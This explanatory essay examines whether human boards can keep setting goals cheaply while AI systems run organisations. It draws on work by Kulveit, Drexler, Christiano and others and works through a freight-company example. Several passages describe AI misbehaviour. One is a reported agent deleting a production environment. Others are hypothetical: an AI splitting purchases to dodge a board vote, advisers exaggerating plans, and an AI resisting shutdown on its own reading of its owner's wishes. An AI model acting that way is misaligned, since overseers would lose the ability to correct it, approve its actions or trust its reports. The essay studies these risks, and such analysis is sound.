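# Can people keep setting the goals cheaply while AI does the work?

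## What would people still decide if AI did the executing?

Goal-setting means choosing and revising an organisation's objectives and approving its major allocations, which are commitments of money, computing power or military force large enough to need approval from the top. Execution means every decision about how to reach those objectives, such as which supplier to use, what price to quote or where to send a ship. In a large company or a government, a handful of people do most of the goal-setting and thousands do the executing.

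AI systems are taking over more of the executing, and people who study the long-run effects disagree about what will happen to the few people at the top. Some expect them to keep choosing the goals with almost no competitive disadvantage, because goals need choosing so rarely. Others expect competition to eliminate human decisions at every level. They disagree mostly about how much growth, speed or power an organisation loses to its rivals by leaving a decision to a human.

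### Why rivals hand decisions to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for the gloomier view. Earlier accounts of AI catastrophe mostly involved a sudden takeover by a hostile system, but Kulveit and colleagues describe people gradually losing influence without any AI seizing power. In their account, economies, cultures and states work tolerably well for people for two reasons. People can steer them directly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems have also always depended on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a government that needs its citizens' labour has some reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. If AI does the labour, that incentive disappears. People's direct influence may then weaken too, since a consumer without a wage can buy little. Losses in one domain lead to losses in others,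 and Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in an irreversible loss of influence.

Competition keeps companies handing work to AI even if nobody wants the overall result. Suppose one retailer gives its purchasing to an AI system that costs a tenth as much as the old department and reorders within seconds. Its competitors can do the same or accept lower margins. Each manager who copies it is making a sensible choice, but no manager decides how much work the industry as a whole hands over.

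States put the same pressure on one another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders who compare human-operated forces with AI ones will find the AI faster, potentially cheaper and free of human limitations, and will come to see refusing to adopt it as irresponsible. As AI takes over more of the work, operations become too opaque and complex for people to oversee meaningfully.

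According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, workers are likely to compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against autonomous AI. Those teams might win on efficiency even though their output expresses systematically different values from the work of people alone. Important work would then drift away from human values while a person still signed it off, so a human name on a decision is fairly weak evidence that a human made it. On this account, whether deferring to an AI is harmful depends on what it does to the person's judgement.

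The thesis is a forecast that assumes AI progress continues without interruption, a premise that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, makes explicit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change objectives, rules and authority. It defines permanent disempowerment as people losing the practical ability to shape important objectives and challenge decisions, with no realistic means of regaining it. A firm could therefore automate its purchasing, dispatching and bookkeeping and still leave people in charge, provided somebody can change the firm's goals.

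The retailer's story shows strong pressure on decisions a firm makes thousands of times a day, but it does not show much about decisions the firm makes once a year.

### Strategic, tactical and operational decisions

Management theory has terms for that difference. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) adopts them from Robert Anthony, a management scholar who in 1964 distinguished the levels of planning and control in an organisation. The scheme now runs as follows.

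- Strategic decisions are long-term and abstract, usually somewhat ill-defined, and hard to prove wrong at the time people make them.
- Tactical decisions are better defined and support a strategy.
- Operational decisions put tactics into effect. They are mostly procedural, and mistakes tend to come to light quickly.

Chin and colleagues place what they call ideals above all of these: an organisation's mission, its very long-range vision, or its ultimate reason for wanting what it wants. Goal-setting, as defined above, includes ideals, strategy and the major allocations, while execution includes tactics and operations.

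A firm can more safely hand over work when mistakes show quickly. It learns of a late parcel the same day, so it can judge an AI dispatcher by its results and correct it. A bad strategy, however, may look fine for years. Chin and colleagues see particular trouble here for people who defer too readily to AI tools after long use, because they can adopt a poor strategic goal on an AI's advice and see no evidence against it for a long time.

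The boundary between levels also depends on who is deciding and in what circumstances. To a delivery company, hiring one driver is an operational matter, while the driver may regard taking the job as tactical or even strategic. Finding food is an operational goal in normal times and a strategic one in a crisis. Nobody can write a permanent list of which decisions count as goal-setting, so an organisation that wants to reserve them for people has to draw a line and expect to misclassify some.

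### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues think discussions of "loss of control" to AI should start with whether people can still get the things they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. Most writing on the subject is instead about people failing to constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a gambler who wins the lottery did not control the win, because luck is not a reliable method.

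This definition allows a lot of delegation. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep, and a delivery company controls its deliveries even though its drivers decide how to drive. By the same reasoning, people could leave all of the driving, routing and pricing to AI without losing control of the company's goals, as long as they still chose those goals themselves. If an AI reliably achieved objectives of its own choosing, people might be comfortable, but they would not have control in this sense.

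Chin and colleagues argue that an organisation must also be able to re-set its goals, because circumstances change and some goals turn out to be unattainable or no longer worth having. If bad weather closes a road, a delivery company has to find another way to move the goods, or cancel the run if the alternative would cost more than the job earns. At a higher level, a retailer may decide to close its shops and sell only online.

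In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and it cut its headcount. It later admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. This is slight evidence against the view that people can't take work back once they hand it to AI, though the reversal depended on having managers who could change their minds and people available to hire.

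An organisation can lose the ability to set goals in several ways. A legislature that cannot convene sets no goals at all, while one deadlocked over a single bill loses the ability only in that area. Sometimes a body keeps a goal that it can no longer change. AI could cause this without any dramatic event. A firm might pay a great deal for a system built for one objective, later want a different one, and find that replacing the system would cost too much. Chin and colleagues observe that one can stay in control of a goal one no longer wants. The failure is then at a higher level, because the goal no longer serves the purposes behind it.

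### Who sets the goals

In a company, the owners and the board they elect set the goals. In a state, this is done by voters and the cabinet or other government that answers to them, directly or through a parliament. Voters choose every few years and in broad terms, while a cabinet can revise a policy within a week. Chin and colleagues remark that if elections came too far apart, people might no longer call the society a democracy.

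Keeping humans in charge of setting goals does not determine which humans set them. A board may control a company, for example, while its workers have no say in its direction.

Chin and colleagues define a goal-setter broadly enough to include an AI agent that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, but such an agent lacks the standing to authorise goals. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) identifies authorisation as the human part of goal-setting. Establishing or revising a goal takes the authority of the principal, the person or body for whom the system acts, and that authority comes from rules that an institution has adopted. AI can analyse, propose and advise before a goal is authorised. When a decision needs sign-off from someone who will answer for it, the sign-off is meaningful only if that person can actually exercise control.

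### Why the debate assumes intent alignment

A board's objectives matter only if the systems below it pursue them. The usual name for this condition is intent alignment. Paul Christiano, a researcher who did much to establish the term, said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". A system trying to do something else is misaligned.

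The definition covers a system's motives but not its competence. An intent-aligned dispatcher can misread an instruction or overlook a side effect, as a conscientious human assistant can. It also has reason to find out what its principal wants, and to weigh how much the answer matters against how annoying the question would be. The definition also doesn't require the principal's wishes to be good, so an intent-aligned system that works for a reckless board will try to carry out reckless plans.

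Arguments about how much competitiveness a company loses by having people set its goals mostly assume intent alignment, less out of optimism than because the question hardly matters without it. If the AI is not trying to do what the board wants, the board's yearly objectives don't constrain it, whether or not keeping the board puts the company at a disadvantage. If intent alignment holds, the remaining question is whether competition alone would push people out. The gradual disempowerment thesis still applies in that case, since Kulveit and colleagues hold that human influence can drain away even when each AI system follows the goals it has received.

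That is still a large assumption. Chin and colleagues describe how, in December 2025, an AI coding agent named Kiro deleted and rewrote an environment at Amazon's cloud-computing business, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. They interpret this as a company inadvertently giving an AI system the authority to re-set goals. Better permissions might have prevented the outage regardless of the agent's goal.

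### A freight company with a human board

Suppose AI systems run a freight company with $1 billion of capital. They quote prices, plan routes, schedule repairs, negotiate fuel contracts and settle claims, and they are intent aligned with the company's board. Shareholders elect the board's human members. The board keeps two powers. It sets the company's objectives once a year, and any spending above 5% of capital ($50 million) needs its approval.

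In January the board might tell the AI to expand refrigerated freight and take on no new debt. The AI then carries out the plan on its own until a purchase is large enough to need the board's vote. If it finds a suitable depot for $40 million, it buys it. If the depot costs $60 million, it writes up the case and waits for a vote. An AI that followed only the letter of the rule might avoid the vote by buying the site as two $30 million parcels, but an intent-aligned one would not, because it would understand why the board set the threshold.

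Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose that over one summer the AI raises prices on its unprofitable rural routes, one route at a time, and by autumn the company has left the region. Every step was operational and no purchase came near $50 million, yet leaving a region looks much like a strategic decision. A well-aligned system might guess that the board would want to hear about it, and ask. If it guesses wrong, the directors find out later, and their remedy is to reset the objectives at the next yearly meeting, by which time some customers will have signed with other companies.

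Suppose the company has a rival with the same capital, trucks and AI models, but no board. When the rival's owners founded it, they gave the AI a single instruction, to make the company as valuable as possible. The AI sets each year's objectives itself and revises them whenever it sees a reason to. When the $60 million depot comes on the market, the AI can buy it that afternoon. If the two companies bid for the same sites and customers year after year, does the one without a board win?

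## Who argues that goal-setting is cheap to keep, and on what premises?

The freight company with a human board can lose to its rival by acting late, because the AI had to wait for a vote, or by acting badly, because the directors voted for the wrong thing. Anyone who thinks a human board is almost no disadvantage has to explain why both losses are small. K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects people to go on choosing strategy while AI systems supply the options. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, instead pictures an AI gathering money and power much as a rival's AI would, with people deciding afterwards how to use them.

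### People choosing from a menu

Drexler, an engineer who wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks of advanced AI as a large collection of services. One service translates, another designs machine parts, another plans experiments, and people ask the services for what they want. No single system has to run everything in pursuit of its own goal.

Drexler expects competition to put AI in direct control of tactical decisions where speed matters. An army that waits for a person to approve each launch of a defensive missile is at a serious disadvantage, and so is a trading firm that competes on speed. He thinks strategy is different because the stakes are higher, there is less hurry and the criteria are often ambiguous. An AI good enough to make an excellent strategic decision is also good enough to propose several excellent options, so a person can make the choice while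 the organisation still gets most of the benefit of the AI's reasoning.

Drexler points out that even if speed matters, a strategy can take years to write and still contain orders for immediate action. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. If the strategy itself must change quickly, a leader can scan a list of good options and choose by instinct. Drexler expects events that require rethinking a strategy at superhuman speed to be rare, particularly if leaders have had excellent advice beforehand.

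The freight company could use the same method. In January the board could authorise the AI to buy any depot on a certain route for up to $80 million, and the AI could then buy the $60 million one the afternoon it came up for sale. This works for depots because directors can anticipate such purchases. For events they can't anticipate, Drexler suggests that an approved strategy could allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. But the AI would then be choosing the strategy for as long as those circumstances lasted, so his case is stronger for ordinary years than for crises.

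A menu of options is also of little use if the adviser slants it. Suppose an AI adviser is scored on results, and one plan would earn the company $10 million. The board has a 50% chance of approving the plan if the adviser describes it frankly and a 90% chance if the adviser exaggerates. The expected gain is $5 million with the frank description and $9 million with the exaggerated one, so the adviser does better by exaggerating. If the adviser is instead scored on what the plan would earn *if the board accepted it*, both descriptions score $10 million and exaggeration gains nothing. Drexler recommends scoring advisers this way. He also expects market pressure in the other direction, because when developers compete for users, the most popular advisers may be the most seductive ones.

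Drexler argues that people can be involved in AI research in several ways and that only one of them slows the work, even though AI research seems to be where human involvement would cause the most delay. AI systems that improve AI could get through many rounds of work while a person reads one report.

- Participation means acting inside the research loop, so that the next step may have to wait for a person.
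- Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. People might judge how well new components perform in real applications, and their judgements then help to train the research systems or direct resources towards productive work.
- Monitoring means watching information flows, resource use and the abilities of finished components, so that people can intervene if something looks dangerous.

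Guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop, and participation is optional. Drexler concludes that "human involvement need not entail delays".

That conclusion covers research on basic techniques, such as algorithms and training methods. Drexler sets aside applications that act directly on the world, many of which he expects to need extensive human involvement, and running a freight company is one such application. Monitoring also adds no delay only until someone has to act on it. An alarm could then stop the research for a week while people investigate.

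Drexler predicts that senior decision-makers will keep their authority unless someone forces them out. As they hand over higher-level decisions, the risk grows and the benefit shrinks, so at some point a sensible leader stops. This is a good reason to think that leaders will want to stay in charge, but a weaker reason to think that their organisations will beat rivals whose owners handed over authority from the start.

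### Gathering influence first and deciding later

Christiano starts from AI systems that have their own aims and compete with people for influence over the long-run future. Suppose such systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had argued that people could divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving people with 99% of the total.

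The symmetry holds only if the human groups can do whatever the AI can do. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power whose use people can decide later. The influence must be flexible because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas the AI may have a fixed aim from the start.

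The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. The group's own AI finds the plan by using the same method the other AI would have used, so nobody has to spy. If the plan is to earn money, the group can copy it exactly, except that the money goes into its own bank account.

If the assumption holds, people who are undecided about their goals are at no disadvantage. The freight company's shareholders don't need to know whether they want the profits for their grandchildren or for a cathedral. Trucks, depots and customers are useful for either goal, and the shareholders' AI can acquire them as fast as the rival's AI can.

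Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, and considers alignment the most important. If people can build powerful AI but cannot get it to serve them, a strategy that begins with building one won't help them. Several other failures come from having people as the source of the goals. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and people could not make the same threat back, because a plague would not hurt the AI. If an AI serves whatever its owner wants, an opponent can manipulate the owner with lies or flattery instead of attacking the AI. Some rivals will also take risks with the world that a cautious group refuses to take.

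People also want things other than influence. Suppose the unaligned AI, with 1% of resources, spends everything on gaining influence, while people spend only a tenth of their 99%. The AI's 1 unit then competes with people's 9.9, so its share of influence rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, since people still hold most of the influence afterwards. He concludes that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on, as long as researchers keep thinking about the exceptions. He adds that a large majority could also stop a dangerous minority outright.

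Christiano's larger aim is to separate competition from deliberation, by which he means people working out, alone and together, what they want. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they had thought things through, but they would have to halt economic growth as well as fighting, since either could give one of them an edge later. Instead, they can leave the competing to their own AI systems, which earn money, fight any wars and keep them safe while they take as long as they need to think. If the AI systems are good enough, the competition has little effect on what Alice and Bob decide they want.

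He sees problems with this. Alice and Bob learn by talking to each other, and every conversation gives Bob a chance to manipulate Alice. Competition also keeps people's thinking honest to some degree, and without it they may put huge resources into projects that nobody really likes. Finally, Alice and Bob can bargain more easily early on, while neither knows who will end up stronger. If they deliberate slowly while their AI systems compete quickly, it will become clear who is stronger before they are ready to bargain.

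A thought experiment about settling space, on which Christiano has drawn, suggests that a civilisation gives up very little by caring about something other than growth. Two civilisations spread from star to star. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with worthwhile lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can also expand at close to top speed and create the worthwhile lives afterwards, in territory they already hold, so they should be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts.

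The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less sure. He argues that even if people solve alignment and nobody needs human labour, values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may be inherently uncompetitive against "locust-like" values that favour growth and power for their own sake. Much depends on whether the thing one cares about can wait. A civilisation that values concerts can hold them after it has settled the planet, but one that refuses to cause suffering must settle it more slowly if the fastest way causes a lot of suffering.

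Gathering influence first is also a response to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose economic power once nobody needs their labour. People would lose their wages, but those who own shares or land would keep those assets, and an intent-aligned AI could invest on their behalf. An owner could compete by letting the AI make as much money as possible without ever checking in, and competition would not require the AI to keep that money.

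On this view, the more likely danger is that a few owners and officials end up with nearly all the influence, because most people own little. Governments could tax the owners and share out the money, if the people running them wanted to. This view also assumes that owners will notice when they are losing control. If flattering assistants sell better than truthful ones, owners could give up influence for years while feeling well served.

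### Can an obedient AI keep up with an ambitious one?

Wei Dai raised the strongest objection in the discussion below Christiano's essay. Alignment researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction from people, for instance by letting them shut it down. Christiano's corrigible AI serves its user's short-term preferences, so it will also respect the user's mistakes. For example, users may fail to understand a subtle strategy, and Dai doubted that they could "steal" a strategy they did not understand. A rival AI that pursues its own long-term goal plans as well as it can and makes no allowance for users' mistakes. Dai saw a basic tension between an AI that defers to people and an AI that wins in the long run.

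Christiano replied that Dai had the wrong sort of preference in mind. He meant an instruction like "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", not one to start a car company because cars sound profitable. Better still, the owner could ask the AI to acquire flexible influence. With that instruction, the AI picks the industry, so the owner can keep the company without having an opinion about cars.

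Dai thought this changed the subject. In earlier writing, Christiano had described systems that learn much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Such a system seems safe because it does not pursue goals its user would find strange, whereas an AI instructed to gain influence may do many things its user would find strange. Dai suspected that Christiano was using the narrow meaning of "short-term preferences" to argue for safety and the broad one to argue for competitiveness.

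Christiano answered that the narrow systems were steps in a training process and did not need to outdo the people overseeing them. The AI that people finally deployed would learn from an even smarter system, which would know everything that unaligned AIs knew about which resources were useful. By "preferences" he meant roughly what a person would want on reflection. A user often can't tell whether she is in control of a situation, so her wish to stay in control has to mean more than a wish to believe she is.

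This answer makes the AI more competitive, but it also lets the AI depart from what its owner decides. Dai pointed out that such an AI might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its owner would on reflection want it to keep running, and might then resist when she tried to switch it off. Christiano replied that developers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case for robustness, even where the owner would not choose it on reflection. The freight company could have an AI that does what the board votes for, or one that does what it thinks the directors would vote for if they were wiser. An owner who cares about making the decisions herself has reason to want the first kind, but may have to accept a less competitive AI.

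Dai also gave the example of a chess player facing a superhuman opponent. She may know that her opponent is getting into better positions and still have no useful response except to let her own chess program choose every move. This is a problem for a player who wants to keep choosing the moves, but not for one who only wants the prize money, since she can let the program play and then collect it.

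### The argument in five premises

The case for cheap goal-setting, put together from these pieces, runs as follows.

1. An organisation makes few goal decisions.
2. Each of these decisions needs little information from people.
3. Execution can carry on while people decide.
4. The AI systems faithfully carry out what people decide.
5. Having people in charge of goals brings benefits of its own, such as trust, legal permission and consent.

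If all five premises hold, an organisation that keeps people in charge of its goals loses little to rivals that don't, and may even gain an advantage. If there are more decisions than expected, or each takes longer, it loses more, though it might still accept the loss.

Drexler's argument relies heavily on there being few decisions, since he treats strategy as something that changes slowly. Faster competition could undermine that. If rivals revise their strategies every week, a board that meets once a year will miss most of the important decisions. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has even imagined a company with an automated chief executive. In less extreme cases, people still disagree about how much human time a realistic schedule would take, as an exchange between the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and David Krueger shows.

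In February 2025, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed that people supply a few hundred bits of well-considered judgement. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, and picking one option out of eight takes three bits, so 300 bits would cover a hundred such choices. The few hundred bits measure only the answers, however. A director who picks one of eight strategies may need weeks of reading to pick well, or may have to trust the AI's summary. The objection that goal-setters know too little therefore applies to Buterin's proposal even if the answers are short.

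Whether execution can continue while a board deliberates depends on the decision. The AI keeps working to this year's objectives while the board discusses next year's, but a competitor may buy the $60 million depot before the directors vote. Advance approval shortens the wait for purchases the board can foresee. The objection that competition moves too fast is strongest against decisions like the depot purchase, where the opportunity may not last.

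The premise that the AI carries out people's decisions faithfully would be false if the AI were misaligned in the ordinary sense. Dai objects that even an AI with good intentions may have to choose between following its owner's decisions closely and competing at full strength.

Drexler gives a modest example of the benefits of human control from engineering design. Finding out what people want is part of the design job, so good human oversight adds value to the product. The example applies better to customers and clients than to the trust of voters or regulators, which would need separate evidence. The argument also depends on the people in charge setting goals reasonably well, because their mistakes could otherwise outweigh the gains from trust.

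### Deciding what the proceeds are for, or deciding strategy

Christiano and Drexler both think humans will be able to keep setting the goals, but they mean different things by it. Christiano means roughly that people can keep the final say over what the proceeds are for, while Drexler means that people can go on choosing strategy as events unfold.

The freight company shows how much these differ. Suppose the board gives up its yearly objectives and its vote on large purchases. It tells the AI to make the company as valuable as possible and to keep the shareholders in control. When the $60 million depot comes up for sale, the AI can buy it that afternoon, just as the rival's AI could. It borrows money, merges the company with others and pulls out of whole regions without asking anyone. Ten years later the shareholders meet and decide whether to take the money, build hospitals or carry on.

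The two companies have competed almost identically for ten years. The shareholders' wish to stay in control might occasionally cost them money, for example if the AI turned down a profitable merger that would have left them with a minority stake. Otherwise they have lost nothing by being human. They made one decision at the start and the next after the contest, when they had time to get the information they needed, so no purchase had to wait for them. The arrangement still depends on the AI being faithful, on courts enforcing ownership, and on the shareholders staying alive and not falling for a clever fraud. But the objections that people are too slow or know too little about freight hardly apply to it.

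If the board gets its powers back, it can choose refrigerated freight in January when the AI would have chosen parcels, and each vote on a depot gives the rival an opening. A defender of this arrangement has to show that the decisions are few and quick, and that the directors choose nearly as well as the AI. Drexler's menu helps with the quality of the choices. If the AI offers three strategies that would earn about the same, the directors can pick the one they like best on other grounds, such as keeping rural customers served, at almost no cost. If one strategy would earn far more than the others, the directors either take it, in which case the AI has in effect decided, or give up profit for their preference. So people can cheaply choose strategy when the best options would earn similar amounts, and how often that happens probably varies a great deal between industries.

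Keeping the final say over the proceeds is cheaper partly because it covers fewer decisions. Money can still build a hospital in ten years' time, but it cannot bring back a species or undo a war. If a government told its AI systems to win a war and leave every other question until afterwards, the fighting would settle many of the questions its citizens cared about. Deferring everything also means that nobody re-sets the company's goals for ten years, and Chin and colleagues treat re-setting goals as part of control.

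As a compromise, the board can include limits in its initial instruction, such as obeying the law, dumping nothing in rivers and staying out of the arms trade. Each limit costs whatever the forbidden business would have earned, but none of them requires a meeting. Such limits work best for harms the directors can name in advance.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a similar division of decisions for a much larger emergency. During the emergency, AI systems would have wide discretion to resolve the risks that powerful AI creates, and possibly other serious risks of the same period. People would keep their options open and stay in control of longer-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth.

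A board that also wants to choose strategy during the contest has to work out how many hours its decisions take and how much a rival can gain in that time.

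## How much human time does goal-setting take, and what does it cost in a race?

### The hours that directors and chief executives put in

Surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors have put the work of a director at a large American company at roughly 250 hours a year, including preparation and meetings. The full board of a very large company typically meets seven or eight times a year. If the freight company had nine such directors, they would work a total of about 2,250 hours a year, a little more than one full-time job.

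Chief executives spend more time on goal-setting. In a 2018 study by Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School, the assistants of 27 chief executives logged what their bosses did, in 15-minute blocks, for 13 weeks. The executives worked 62.5 hours a week on average and spent 72% of that time in meetings. They spent about 21% of their working time on strategy, which comes to 13 hours a week, or some 630 hours over a 48-week year, and more than a third reacting to whatever came up.

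The freight company's board and a chief executive's strategy work would together take nearly 2,900 hours a year, or about a year and a half of one person's working time. This is only a rough guide to a company run by AI, because Porter and Nohria's executives were also managing thousands of people. They spent some of their strategy time persuading managers, which wouldn't be necessary if AI replaced those managers. But directors might want to spend longer checking an AI than checking a chief executive they have known for ten years.

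This costs little money. Suppose each of the nine directors costs the company $300,000 a year, or $2.7 million in total, and capital earns 10% a year. After 20 years the company would be about 2.3% smaller than a rival that had paid no directors and reinvested the difference. The cost of directors also doesn't rise much with company size, so the effect would be very small for a company ten times as large.

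Delay is the more serious problem. A board that meets eight times a year has about 46 days between meetings, so a question that comes up at a random time waits 23 days on average for the next meeting. Directors can hold an emergency call, but someone has to arrange it, and the directors have to read material beforehand. The vote on the $60 million depot might take each director ten minutes, but waiting for it might delay the purchase by three weeks.

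### A short answer after a long read

The directors' answers contain very little information for the hours spent on them. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so doubling the number of options adds only one bit. A choice among a thousand strategies takes about 10 bits, and a choice among a million about 20.

An instruction can be shorter still if the receiver already knows the context. The information in an answer is log₂(1/P) bits, where P is the probability the receiver assigned to that answer beforehand. Suppose the freight company's AI is 90% sure that the board will stay in refrigerated freight. The board's answer carries only 0.15 bits if it does stay, but 6.6 bits if it picks an option the AI thought only 1% likely. Similarly, "Same as last year, but no new debt" gives an AI a complete strategy if it has last year's plan, but is nearly useless otherwise.

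Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimate that human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, presses about ten keys a second at 120 words a minute, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is predictable. At that rate, a director could convey Buterin's few hundred bits in about half a minute, and 9 million bits in her 250 hours a year.

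So giving the answer takes little of the time. Suppose the papers for one meeting run to 200 pages of 400 words each. At 250 words a minute, a director needs more than five hours to read them, and she may then cast a vote that conveys three bits of information.

### What a check-in costs if the work stops

A check-in, where the AI reports to people and takes instructions, blocks if work stops until they answer. Suppose a project used to take 100 weeks, including one week waiting for directors' approval. AI can now do the other 99 weeks of work ten times faster, but the directors take as long as before. The project now takes 9.9 weeks of work and one week of waiting, or 10.9 weeks in total. A rival that also lets its AI handle the approvals finishes in 10 weeks.

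In general, if approvals take a share p of the original timeline and everything else runs s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to show that adding processors helps less and less if part of a program has to run in sequence. If p is 1% and the AI works 10 times faster than people, the company with a board speeds up 9.2 times and its rival 10 times. If the AI works 100 times faster, the company speeds up 50 times and the rival 100. At 1,000 times, the figures are 91 and 1,000. However fast the AI gets, the company's speed-up stays below 1/p, which here is 100.

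The same week of waiting therefore slows the company by 8% at first, then by half, and finally by 91%. A board that barely slows the company with today's AI could slow it severely with faster AI, even if the directors change nothing. To stay within 10% of its rival's speed, the company can wait about 108 hours for each year's worth of work at the old speed when the AI is ten times faster than people, just under ten hours when it is 100 times faster, and about 58 minutes when it is 1,000 times faster.

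One per cent may also be too low. If a single question a year stopped all work for the average wait of 23 days, p would be about 6%. Even with AI only ten times faster than people, the company would then speed up 6.4 times instead of 10.

Few companies could run 1,000 times faster, because much of their work isn't thinking. Trucks still take days to cross a continent, concrete still has to set, and customers still take a week to reply. Suppose nobody can speed up 20% of the original timeline, and AI does the rest 1,000 times faster. A rival that doesn't wait for its board then speeds up about 5.0 times, while a company that also waits 1% of the original timeline for its board speeds up 4.7 times. Waiting for the board slows the company by about 5% however fast the AI becomes, because the rival spends most of its time waiting too.

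Human approvals therefore slow work down most when it has no other slow step, as in trading, writing software or attacking computer networks. They matter much less in freight or construction. AI research is probably somewhere in between, since researchers have to wait for training runs and new chips.

### Letting the work continue

The 91% loss occurs if everything stops while the directors think, which is the worst way to organise a check-in. Usually the AI can act on its best guess of what the board will say and correct course when the answer comes, so the company loses only the work it did in the wrong direction.

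Suppose the board overrules the AI's guess one time in ten, and half of the work done during the wait is then useless. On average, 5% of the work done while waiting is wasted. The table compares this company with the other two, again with approvals taking 1% of the original timeline. It assumes that the company always has other work to do.

| Speed of AI relative to people | Rival with no board | Board, work stops | Board, work continues |
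|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 9.2 | 9.95 |
| 100 times | 100 | 50 | 95 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 91 | 952 |

If the AI keeps working while it waits for the board, the loss levels off at about 5%, because at most that share of the work is wasted even when all of it is done during waits. So a company whose AI guesses the board's decisions well can keep its board with only a modest loss, even at very high speeds.

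The 5% figure is too optimistic if later work depends on earlier guesses. By the time the directors have answered one question, a very fast AI may have reached four more that all depend on the first. If each guess has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59%, so the AI may have to discard much more of its work. It could reduce the loss by starting with work that would be useful whatever the board decides, as a builder can order the bricks while the client chooses between two kitchens.

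A bigger problem is that some actions can't be undone. In the table's bottom row, the AI finishes the whole project in about 17 hours, days before the directors vote. If they vote no, the AI has to reverse what it has already done, which is easy for a pricing plan but expensive for a merger. An organisation that lets the AI continue with everything else will probably still want it to wait for approval on decisions that are both large and irreversible, and those decisions will slow the organisation most.

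A payment can sometimes turn a blocking decision into a non-blocking one. When the $60 million depot comes up for sale, the AI could pay the seller a $600,000 deposit to hold it for a month. If the deposit counts towards the price and the board approves nine purchases in ten, the company loses an average of $60,000 per depot, or 0.1% of the price. But the seller may refuse to wait if the rival is offering cash that afternoon.

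### When should an AI ask?

An organisation can also use less human time by having the AI ask fewer questions, provided it picks the right ones. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI agent should make that choice. Their agent answers on its own, then decides whether to keep that answer or get help from a person, a software tool or another source. They call it a missed-support error when the agent goes ahead alone and help would have improved the result. The aim is to ask as rarely as possible while keeping those errors below a chosen rate.

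They prove that the best policy is for the agent to estimate, in each case, the probability that help would make a material difference, and to ask when that probability is above a threshold. Every request is equally burdensome in their set-up, so the agent should ask where help is most likely to matter. This probability is different from how unsure the agent is. An AI might be very unsure which of two depots is better and still have no reason to ask directors who know less about depots than it does. But if it is fairly sure that the board wants to leave the countryside, it may still have good reason to ask, because a wrong guess would matter and the directors know the answer.

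Kiyani and colleagues tested three language models on diagnosing patients, answering questions about data tables, planning household chores and solving hard maths problems. When the models had to decide when to request help, they did it badly. Depending on the model and the task, they requested help in 23% to 76% of cases and missed 11% to 71% of the cases where it would have mattered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 90.8% of the maths problems alone and 92.2% with help. It requested help on 65.4% of the problems, though help made the difference in only 4.2%.

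On a thousand such problems, the AI would make 654 requests to fix about 36 answers, and would miss another six that could have been fixed. If each request took a person ten minutes, the company would pay for about three hours of human time per corrected answer. An AI like this would make goal-setting look far more expensive than it needs to be.

Kiyani and colleagues then added a separate program that watches the agent and learns from experience which cases need help. They set it to miss no more of the important cases than the model missed on its own. The version that learned from the content of each question asked less often in all 12 combinations of model and task. So better software can remove some of the human time that AI systems waste today. All three models were well behind the best available in 2026, and newer ones may ask more sensibly without the extra program.

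No people took part in these experiments. The help was extra medical facts from a dataset, a database program, the locations of objects in a simulated house or hints from a stronger AI model. Kiyani and colleagues also measured cost only by counting requests, but a question that holds up a $60 million purchase costs much more than one about the colour of the trucks. A freight company would have to compare the value of asking with its cost in money. If there is a 10% chance that the board would reject the depot, and buying it against the board's wishes would be a $5 million mistake, asking is worth about $500,000. If asking means a 10% chance of losing a purchase worth $3 million, it costs $300,000, so the AI should ask.

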